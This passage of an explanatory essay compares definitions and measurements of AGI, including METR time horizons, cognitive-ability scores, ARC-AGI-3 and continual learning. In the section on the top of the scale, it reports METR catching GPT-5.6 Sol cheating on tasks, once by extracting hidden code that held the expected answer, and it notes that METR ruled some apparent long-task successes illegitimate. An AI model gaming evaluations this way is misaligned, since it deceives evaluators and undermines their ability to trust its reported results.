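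An agent's level therefore depends on its breadth as well as its best work. Suppose an agent writes code better than 99% of programmers but schedules meetings worse than the median secretary and bargains worse than the median buyer. If it is also below the median on most other tasks, it is still only Emerging, even if it can write very long programs.

Morris and colleagues chose skilled adults because, as Todd explains, employers hire people who specialise in a job, so beating randomly selected people at it is not very interesting. But hardly any individual person would meet this standard, or the one in OpenAI's Charter.

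The choice of tasks also matters. Lassiter and Bent report that Morris and colleagues want tasks with real social, economic or artistic value to people. Morris and colleagues do not require consciousness or physical ability, though they count physical ability as adding to a system's generality. They do require metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill. An agent could therefore complete every job on a long list and still fall short of AGI because it could not learn a skill that the list left out.

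*Levels of AGI* rates a system only on its capabilities, so how it does any of this doesn't affect its level. An agent that learns a procedure by writing itself instructions would rate as highly as one whose underlying model changed, provided the instructions worked. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Morris and colleagues allowed that later definitions might include processes if research into the internal workings of models ever made processes measurable.

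Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five levels of generality for agents, based on the range of tasks an agent has mastered. This would help classify coding agents, which can do far more than a chess program but are much better at software than at most other things.

Most people who apply the scale have put current systems near the bottom. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that Morris and colleagues rated the systems of around 2024 as only Emerging, and Todd notes that the 2025 update of *Levels of AGI* did not move them up. Writing when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were recent, Todd thought AI was still worse than almost everyone at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as hiring a contractor to decorate a bathroom. He also listed learning from long experience and judging how confident to be among its weaknesses.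 Stronger models have come out since, so parts of his list may be out of date. The placements on the scale are also judgements, because nobody has run a test that covers "most tasks". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls the levels a first step and proposes a more detailed way to measure progress.

### How METR measures a task's length

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a narrower but numerical measure called the "time horizon". This is the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person.

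METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. An agent then tries each task six times. METR plots its successes and failures against the human times and fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

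According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the time a person takes, the chance of success is therefore

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* controls how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. It reaches 80% at a shorter length, where (*t*/*h*)^*b* is one quarter.

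METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though many misread it as the time an agent can run alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes. Sequoia's 31 minutes is a running time, and a human recruiter might have needed days for the same search. A task also counts as long only if its parts are connected. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

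Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives both horizons for six models, taken from METR's data file in October 2026. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
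| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The required success rate can even change the order of the models. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon at 50% but a shorter one at 80%, although the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be noise. (The 12 hours and 70 minutes that Huxiu gives for GPT-6 are the same as the figures for Opus 4.6, and probably belong to that model.)

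Even an 80% success rate would be low for most employees. Extending the formula for Opus 4.6 gives an estimate of 95% success at tasks of about five minutes, but METR cautions that measuring very high success rates would take many more tasks than it has. The formula may also be wrong about how difficulty changes with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

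### The top of the scale

The highest values are the least certain, because METR has few tasks long enough that the best agents fail them. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The human completion times for long tasks are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and relied on estimates for the rest. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged collection as "nearly saturated".

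For example, Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours looked like a sudden doubling, but the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few tasks that could set an upper limit on its ability. The jump could be real or a statistical accident. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the uncertainty in human completion times matters. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable. They would change by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as two people's times usually differ.

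Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard harness. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to more than a year, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

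This is awkward for definitions that disregard process. Sequoia holds that whether an agent gets something done matters more than how, and *Levels of AGI* takes a similar view of how abilities arise. A defender can reply that an agent that copies the answer has not done the task, because the task was to write a working program and the test was only a check. That seems right, but applying it requires looking at how the agent got its result. METR uses both automatic checks and human reviewers for this. Metavert cites a report from May in which METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

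### What repairing errors can do

A simple calculation gives some support to Sequoia's emphasis on iteration. Suppose an agent gets each step of a 100-step job right 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and any uncorrected error ruins the job. If the agent corrects none of its errors, its chance of finishing is 0.99^100, or 37%. If it notices and repairs 80% of them, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of finishing rises to 0.998^100, or 82%.

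The agent now usually finishes the job, although it is no better at any single step. The job length it can complete half the time grows from about 69 steps to about 346. In general, with an error rate *e* and a repair rate *r*, the chance of finishing *n* steps is (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*. Raising the repair rate from 80% to 90% therefore helps exactly as much as halving the error rate. This fits METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), which attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

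However, independence is a strong assumption, and METR's data are evidence against it. If agents failed only through random slips at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but in the table above it is between a quarter and a tenth. Some tasks must therefore be much harder for an agent than others of the same length. METR saw this directly with GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts or steps would not have helped much with the tasks it always failed.

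The repair rate also depends on the type of work. When a program crashes or fails a test, the agent can see that something is wrong. In the expenses example, the only sign of trouble was one implausibly large number, and the recruiting agent had no sign that its candidate was the wrong one. If the agent in the calculation could repair only 20% of its errors because the rest were invisible, its chance of finishing 100 steps would be 45% instead of 82%. An agent also cannot undo some errors it notices, such as sending an email to the wrong client. An agent can therefore do well on long coding tasks and badly on other jobs with the same number of steps.

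### Does success carry over to messier work?

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks this makes them so unrealistic that one can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace workers. He quotes differences from real work that METR itself lists, including that no task requires dealing with other agents, few involve a scarce resource, and few penalize mistakes. He also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and unrepresentative group.

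METR accepts much of this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests graded it. Time horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other benchmarks, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential growth but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. An agent may have a horizon of twelve hours in software and a few minutes elsewhere, so its software horizon alone cannot show that it is general.

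In November 2026 METR extended its tests to longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two that depend on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. A likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Success is easy to reward when a computer can check the answer, as in coding or mathematics, and hard to reward when it is vague or takes months to appear. The failure to design useful evaluations is weak evidence about whether agents match the median adult, because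 most people could not design one either. The comparison on philosophical arguments is stronger evidence.

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in the company's own research without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

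An early version of Claude Mythos Preview would succeed 80% of the time on METR tasks about three hours long. Months later, OpenAI's agents were succeeding less than half the time on tasks of that length. Ramez Naam concludes from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work, and that the gap is widening.

The comparison is rough, since the models, the tasks and the ways of estimating human time all differ. At least part of the gap arises because METR's times come from people who are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knew the project would be faster. If OpenAI's three hours is the time one of its own researchers would need, it could correspond to a much longer task on METR's scale. But this is also a reason to take the lower number seriously, because employers mostly pay for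 work by people who know the job. Success on OpenAI's shorter tasks did double in seven months, which shows that progress extends to messier work.

Some experiments put an AI agent in charge of a whole enterprise. Robert Wiblin (2026) describes simulated vending-machine businesses, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers these experiments odd, but the best attempts so far to measure the difference between clean and messy work. He thinks the size and nature of that difference is one of the main open questions in forecasting AGI. Todd rates AI as worse than almost all people at running a vending machine when a customer is trying to swindle it.

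Huxiu reports that a small shop in San Francisco, run by an AI on its own, lost $62,000 in its first four months. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved employees' requests for leave without considering the consequences. The loss alone proves little, because many new shops lose money under human managers and there is no similar shop to compare it with. The mistakes are more informative. Paying rent and answering a request for leave are short, easy tasks, and an agent would probably pass a test on either. The difficulty is in remembering to pay the rent without being asked, and in seeing that approving one employee's request could leave the shop with no staff that day.

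Huxiu also describes successes, such as a website that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, built with GPT-6 Astra. Visitors can walk through the ancient Library of Alexandria, read its scrolls and compare historians' theories of its destruction. The project combined programming, historical research, design and storytelling, and Mollick says the model can keep working on a single job for days. However, he had early access to the model, as did most of the people behind the favourable examples, and a site made for fun doesn't require dealing with outside parties such as a landlord.

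Agents like these satisfy Sequoia's definition, and would even if they failed most of the time. They do not clearly meet the criteria in *Levels of AGI* for any level above Emerging. The best of them may well be Competent or Expert at software, but "most tasks" includes much work like the shop's, where the evidence is thin and mostly unfavourable. A longer time horizon in software would not change that. Better evidence would come from having agents run several ordinary businesses for a year and comparing them with similar businesses run by human managers.

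## Must AGI think and learn as people do?

The AI that ran the San Francisco shop apparently forgot to pay the rent. Under an economic-value or task-completion definition, this matters only for the money lost or the task left undone. Under a cognitive-profile definition, the forgetting itself counts against the AI, because memory is one of the human abilities a system has to match. Under a skill-acquisition definition, it matters more whether the AI would learn from the mistake and run the shop better the following year.

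### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which underlies most modern IQ tests. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many kinds of test and looking for scores that rise and fall together. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) describes the theory as having three layers: dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, fewer broad abilities above them, and general intelligence at the top.

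Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten abilities from the theory's broad abilities and weight each at 10%. A system that does everything on the list scores 100% and counts as AGI.

| Ability | A sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
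| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a card-sorting rule from feedback alone | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot the flat pattern that won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
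| Speed | Find the largest number in a list quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The definition describes tasks and gives some examples, but it has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system using the best tests available at the time. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but it also makes grading less precise, and two graders may reach different totals. The tasks don't include physical skills, and the examples are all in English.

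GPT-5's scores are very uneven, with full marks in mathematics but fewer than half the points for vision. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) examines the weak areas more closely. (Adam Khoja is one of Hendrycks's co-authors.) On a set of spatial puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% fifteen months later, while the human average was 88.9%. On a test of whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. They also did worse than most people on an IQ test made of visual patterns, but the top models gained 15 to 40 points when they received the same puzzles as written descriptions. Some of their apparent reasoning errors may therefore come from difficulty interpreting images.

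These scores describe a model from August 2025. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September 2026, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* compared GPT-6 Astra's published results with many proposed tests of general intelligence, and noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. Newer models would probably score well above 57%, but it is hard to guess by how much, because the largest single gap was in memory.

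### What a zero does to the total

Each of the ten abilities is worth at most ten points, so a system that stores nothing in long-term memory cannot score more than 90%. GPT-5 scored 57%. If its developers had perfected everything except storage, its score would have risen by 33 points, to 90%.

How much a lack of long-term memory matters depends on the passing score. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a system will score above 95% by the end of 2028. To reach that score, a system with full marks everywhere else would still need more than half of the points for memory storage. If the passing score were 90%, however, it could pass without being able to remember anything from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a system with 90% overall and zero for storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited it, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores along with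 the total.

Fourati would replace the average itself, because it lets a strength make up for a complete absence. He uses a family of averages

*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*)/10)^(1/*p*),

where the *s* values are the ten scores and *p* controls how far one ability can compensate for another. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean (multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root), and far below 0 it approaches the lowest score. Fourati's summary measure averages the results for *p* between −1 and 1. It gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%.

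The idea is sensible, but the geometric mean depends heavily on how zeros are handled. A single zero makes the whole mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth and gets 16% for GPT-5. Replacing them with 1% would give about 39%, and no memory test can distinguish between the two replacement values. Fourati also says that 24% is close to GPT-5's score on a difficult set of reasoning puzzles, where two versions of the model got about 10% and 18%. This is weak support because the 24% and the puzzle scores measure different things.

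The equal weights are open to a similar complaint. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to favour breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 averages 97% on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and 40% on the other seven abilities. If the first three made up 60% of the total, GPT-5 would score 74%. If they made up 10%, it would score 46%. The claim that GPT-5 was about halfway to AGI therefore depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of weights. The second half may also take more or less work than the first.

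This objection doesn't undermine the definition itself, because a system with full marks in everything scores 100% under any weights. Doubts about which abilities belong on the list are a more serious problem. A woman deaf from birth would lose nearly all the points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Full marks are therefore sufficient evidence of human-level breadth, but they are a higher standard than we apply to people.

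### Long context and search as substitutes for memory

GPT-5 could read very long documents and search the web, and both abilities can look like memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another.

In the first of these, developers put everything the model might need, such as all the code in a large program, into the context window. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the window as working memory, like what a person holds in mind while doing a sum. Using it as a long-term store takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's ability to pick out what matters, and does not work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that real storage might be a small add-on module whose weights keep changing as the system gains experience.

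Models also often state false things from memory, and search is supposed to fix this. Hendrycks and colleagues think it hides two problems: the model still can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no lasting record of its own experiences that it can update. A search engine can find the date of a battle, but it can't find what a client complained about last spring unless someone wrote that down.

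Someone could answer that people use notebooks too, and whether an agent's stored notes count as memory depends on what one counts as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues care how an agent gets the answer because they are trying to test an underlying ability, while Sequoia and *Levels of AGI* disregard process.

### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's framework from March 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also divides the mind into ten parts, but different ones. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

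Mathematics and writing are not separate faculties in this framework, although they provide a fifth of the points in the other scheme. Learning and memory are separate faculties because one can fail without the other. A system has a learning problem if it recalls old facts but cannot take in a correction, and a memory problem if it takes in the correction but loses it a week later. The framework also lists prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something at the right time. The AI in the shop seems to have lacked this ability when the rent was due.

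The method of scoring differs even more. DeepMind's researchers propose giving the same private tests, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The result for each faculty is the percentage of people the system outperforms. There is no overall total, so a high score in one faculty cannot hide a low one in another, and the dispute about weights mostly disappears. (It can return at a lower level, when testers combine several tasks into one score for a faculty.)

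In the DeepMind scheme, a system that falls below the human median on any of ten faculties has a significant weakness, and one above the median on all ten can match at least half of the sample. It would match at least half on each faculty, but not the same half each time. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share is higher, but most people would still fall below the median on at least one faculty. A system could therefore have a "significant cognitive weakness" and still be as well-rounded as the average adult.

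No real system has a DeepMind profile yet. The published examples are hypothetical, and the researchers say good tests are scarce for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. When Google DeepMind announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, it also launched a public hackathon to build the missing tests.

DeepMind's researchers want to test whole systems with their built-in tools, and they accept any method of remembering that works. Their scheme might therefore give an agent credit for a method that Hendrycks and colleagues would call a contortion.

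Both schemes use people as the standard, so one objection is that a machine might be generally intelligent in some other way. DeepMind's researchers admit that some parts of human cognition may not matter for machines, and that machines can already sense things in ways people can't, such as by measuring distance with lasers. They defend the human standard on practical grounds, because they expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. That seems plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how each faculty relates to performance in real work.

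### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

It is possible to define intelligence without mentioning people at all. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did so in their 2007 paper, turning the idea of achieving goals in a wide range of environments into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*.

π is the agent, and Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is its universal intelligence. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. *K*(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more.

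For example, an environment with a 3-bit description has a weight of 2^(−3), or 1/8, and one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024. A perfect score in the first adds as much to the total score as perfect scores in 128 environments like the second. The agent starts without knowing which environment it is in and has to find out by acting. It loses reward while it does, so fast learners score higher.

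Researchers can only approximate Υ, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no general method can find the shortest program that describes an environment. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can determine which of those will ever stop. According to AGI Society, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe have designed a practical test along these lines that generates environments automatically and allows for agents that work at different speeds.

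Because the environments and their weights are defined mathematically, a human gets a score like any other agent. This avoids favouring human strengths, but the weights are still arbitrary because they depend on program length, which varies with the programming language. For example, a language with a built-in command for chess would make chess very simple and give it a lot of weight.

Useful work has almost no weight in the formula, so an agent could fail at every office job and lose almost none of its score. If an accounts department takes at least 1,000 bits to describe, its weight is at most 2^(−1000), which is far less than one divided by the number of atoms in the visible universe. Legg later co-wrote DeepMind's framework, which measures performance against a sample of adults. This change suggests that a usable standard has to refer to people.

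### Skill that training data can buy

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that most tests of AI measure skill at particular tasks, which on its own is poor evidence of intelligence. A high score may show only that a developer supplied enough training data or built in enough knowledge, and with unlimited data a developer can achieve any level of skill at a known task. A chess program can beat every human player and be unable to learn draughts. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system uses its built-in knowledge and experience to acquire new skills.

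His full definition is mathematical, but its core is roughly a ratio:

intelligence ≈ (skill gained × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalising is harder the more the new situations differ from the ones the system has practised on. Suppose two systems both learn to win 90% of their games at an unfamiliar board game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20,000. They would score equally on a test of skill, but if they began with the same knowledge, Chollet would rate the first far higher.

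He published a set of puzzles, known as ARC, with the paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require little knowledge beyond basics such as counting and recognising objects. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that now runs the series, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The efficiency requirement excludes systems that need thousands of times more practice than a person.

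In the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, a system has to explore small game-like environments without instructions and discover the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says the test isolates demands that agents also face in real tasks, including novelty, ambiguity and planning. The test also counts how many actions a system needs, and GPT-6 Astra used fewer than the median human on 96% of levels. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize still does not regard a top score as proof of AGI, because the puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

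The result also depends heavily on what counts as experience. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes inside the game, but not its earlier training, during which a language model reads far more text than anyone could in a lifetime. If a developer trains a model on thousands of similar games, the model may need very few actions in the next one because of that training. A complete account would include the training, but it would then also have to include a person's childhood, and perhaps the millions of years of evolution that shaped the human brain. Nobody knows how to measure all of these on the same scale.

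Learning efficiency also may not be a single quantity. The essay *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5* suggests that learning to drive in a few dozen hours, learning a new job and finding the trick that solves a hard mathematical problem may be quite different abilities. If so, a system could learn to solve puzzles faster than people do but learn jobs more slowly.

An employer might also object that she pays for skill. If a program does the accounts correctly, she has no reason to care whether it learned from twenty examples or twenty million. The skill-acquisition definition deliberately does not count work that a system has already mastered, so a company could automate a large share of existing jobs by buying one skill after another and never produce AGI in this sense. The reply is that jobs keep changing and every workplace is different, so at some point the system has to learn skills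 on the job.

### A worker who improves and a model that does not

The best-known version of this reply is *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), an essay Dwarkesh Patel wrote for his Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. These are short tasks that involve only language, and he rated the results five out of ten. The lack of improvement bothered him more than the quality. His human editors had become very good by noticing what worked with the audience and what interested him, but he found no way to give a model that kind of experience. In his view, people are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise.

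The cause is that a model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and using the model does not change them. A model can still learn from text in its context window. Patel found that a model's suggestions improved noticeably after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. This limitation remained common in 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* notes that many current systems learn only during training or within the context window, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says GPT-6 Astra can teach itself for one session.

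Patel compares the usual remedy, better written instructions, to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker and fails, and the notes get longer. No student would learn to play this way. Patel thinks compaction has the same weakness. Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement that he and the agent had worked hard on, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

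An invented example shows why an ordinary benchmark can fail to reveal the problem. A new bookkeeper makes mistakes in 20% of her entries at first, but her error rate falls steadily to 4% over six months and stays there. An agent's error rate stays at 10% throughout. The agent easily wins a test given on the first day, but the bookkeeper overtakes it in less than four months, and her error rate averages 8% over the year.

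The agent's 10% would not stay fixed, because developers release better models every few months. A new model may well be a better bookkeeper in general, but it won't have learned from its predecessor's year of work which supplier always sends invoices twice. Frequent retraining could narrow this gap. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied to Patel that developers might train models further on data from the models' work every week, and eventually every day, until this amounted to continuous learning.

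Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, also replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. In his view, AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but these are differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He also doubts that learning is what holds agents back in most jobs. When he wrote, in 2025, agents could not match a human programmer given three hours, and he blamed ordinary confusion. Agents can now do much longer programming tasks, although their weights still don't change while they work. This suggests that Greenblatt was right about programming, but it is weaker evidence about jobs that depend on knowing particular people and their preferences.

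The disagreement has large practical consequences. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, told Dwarkesh Patel that even if AI progress stopped, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel thinks less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear in that case. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points to companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. But a developer might sensibly pay for this training for a few years while working on a better method. Patel himself expects continual learning to be solved gradually. In the same month, he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that developers would probably release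 an early form of it in 2026, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

Khoja and Hiscott are more optimistic, though they agree that long-term storage is the obstacle. They think developers need a breakthrough there on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, but they expect ordinary engineering to close every other gap in GPT-5's profile. Khoja later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast.

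A system without continual learning may still have general intelligence, even if Patel is right about jobs. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. He could not live independently, but he could talk and reason, and he scored above average on an IQ test. Few people would say he had lost his general intelligence, though Nilsson's requirement that a general system be "educable" would have excluded him from most of the jobs on the list. Molaison could still learn some skills. Over several days he got better at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, although he never remembered practising. An agent with a file of notes has almost the opposite condition, since it can look up what happened yesterday but is no more skilled than it was then.

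## Do abilities that come from tools belong to the system?

GPT-6 Astra has two official scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that tests how efficiently a system learns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the day the model launched in September 2026, reports 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The model was the same both times, and neither harness gave it a web search, a calculator or a way to run programs. The harnesses differed in how much of its own earlier work the model got back before each move. Astra's score is nearly perfect if it gets credit for everything it did in the better harness, but well short of that if it gets credit only for what it did in the plainer one.

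### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, can undo moves and can click on cells, but gets no instructions about what the keys do or how to win. The board changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang et al., 2026) describes two of the games. In one, the player crosses a maze while disarming turrets. In the other, rewinding time creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to arrange several ghosts to hold switches open. Later levels combine rules the player discovered in earlier ones.

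According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The score for a level compares the agent's moves with those of a typical successful person:

level score = (human moves / agent's moves)², up to a maximum of 115%.

If a person needs 10 moves, an agent that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so an agent that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most 67%.

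Scoring counts only moves made in the game. An agent can reason for an hour or test a plan in a simulation without lowering its score, so software that helps it plan outside the game can raise its score directly. The claim that "humans can solve 100%" means that at least two people in ten solved each game, not that most people solved them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the recorded human games that the average tester scored 48%.

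The games come in three sets: 25 public games that anyone can play, 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and another 55 reserved for a competition. *Schema* (2026), a paper about a harness for these games, notes that the two hidden sets are not available for general academic use, so outside teams report results on the public games. Their scores are hard to compare with official ones because ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as materially easier, while ARC Prize's current testing policy says they are harder than the semi-private ones. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the official harness, which fits the older description.

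### Why memory mattered more than thinking time

ARC Prize calls its plainer harness "Standard" and the other "Provider Adapter". It ran Astra in both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies. All of these scores are for the semi-private games, and the figures in brackets are the cost of each run to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
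|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,100) | 98.6% ($17,300) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,300) | 98.4% ($18,100) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,700) | 99.9% ($18,800) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,100) | 98.4% ($19,300) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,200) | 98.0% ($21,300) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,800) | 96.7% ($23,500) |

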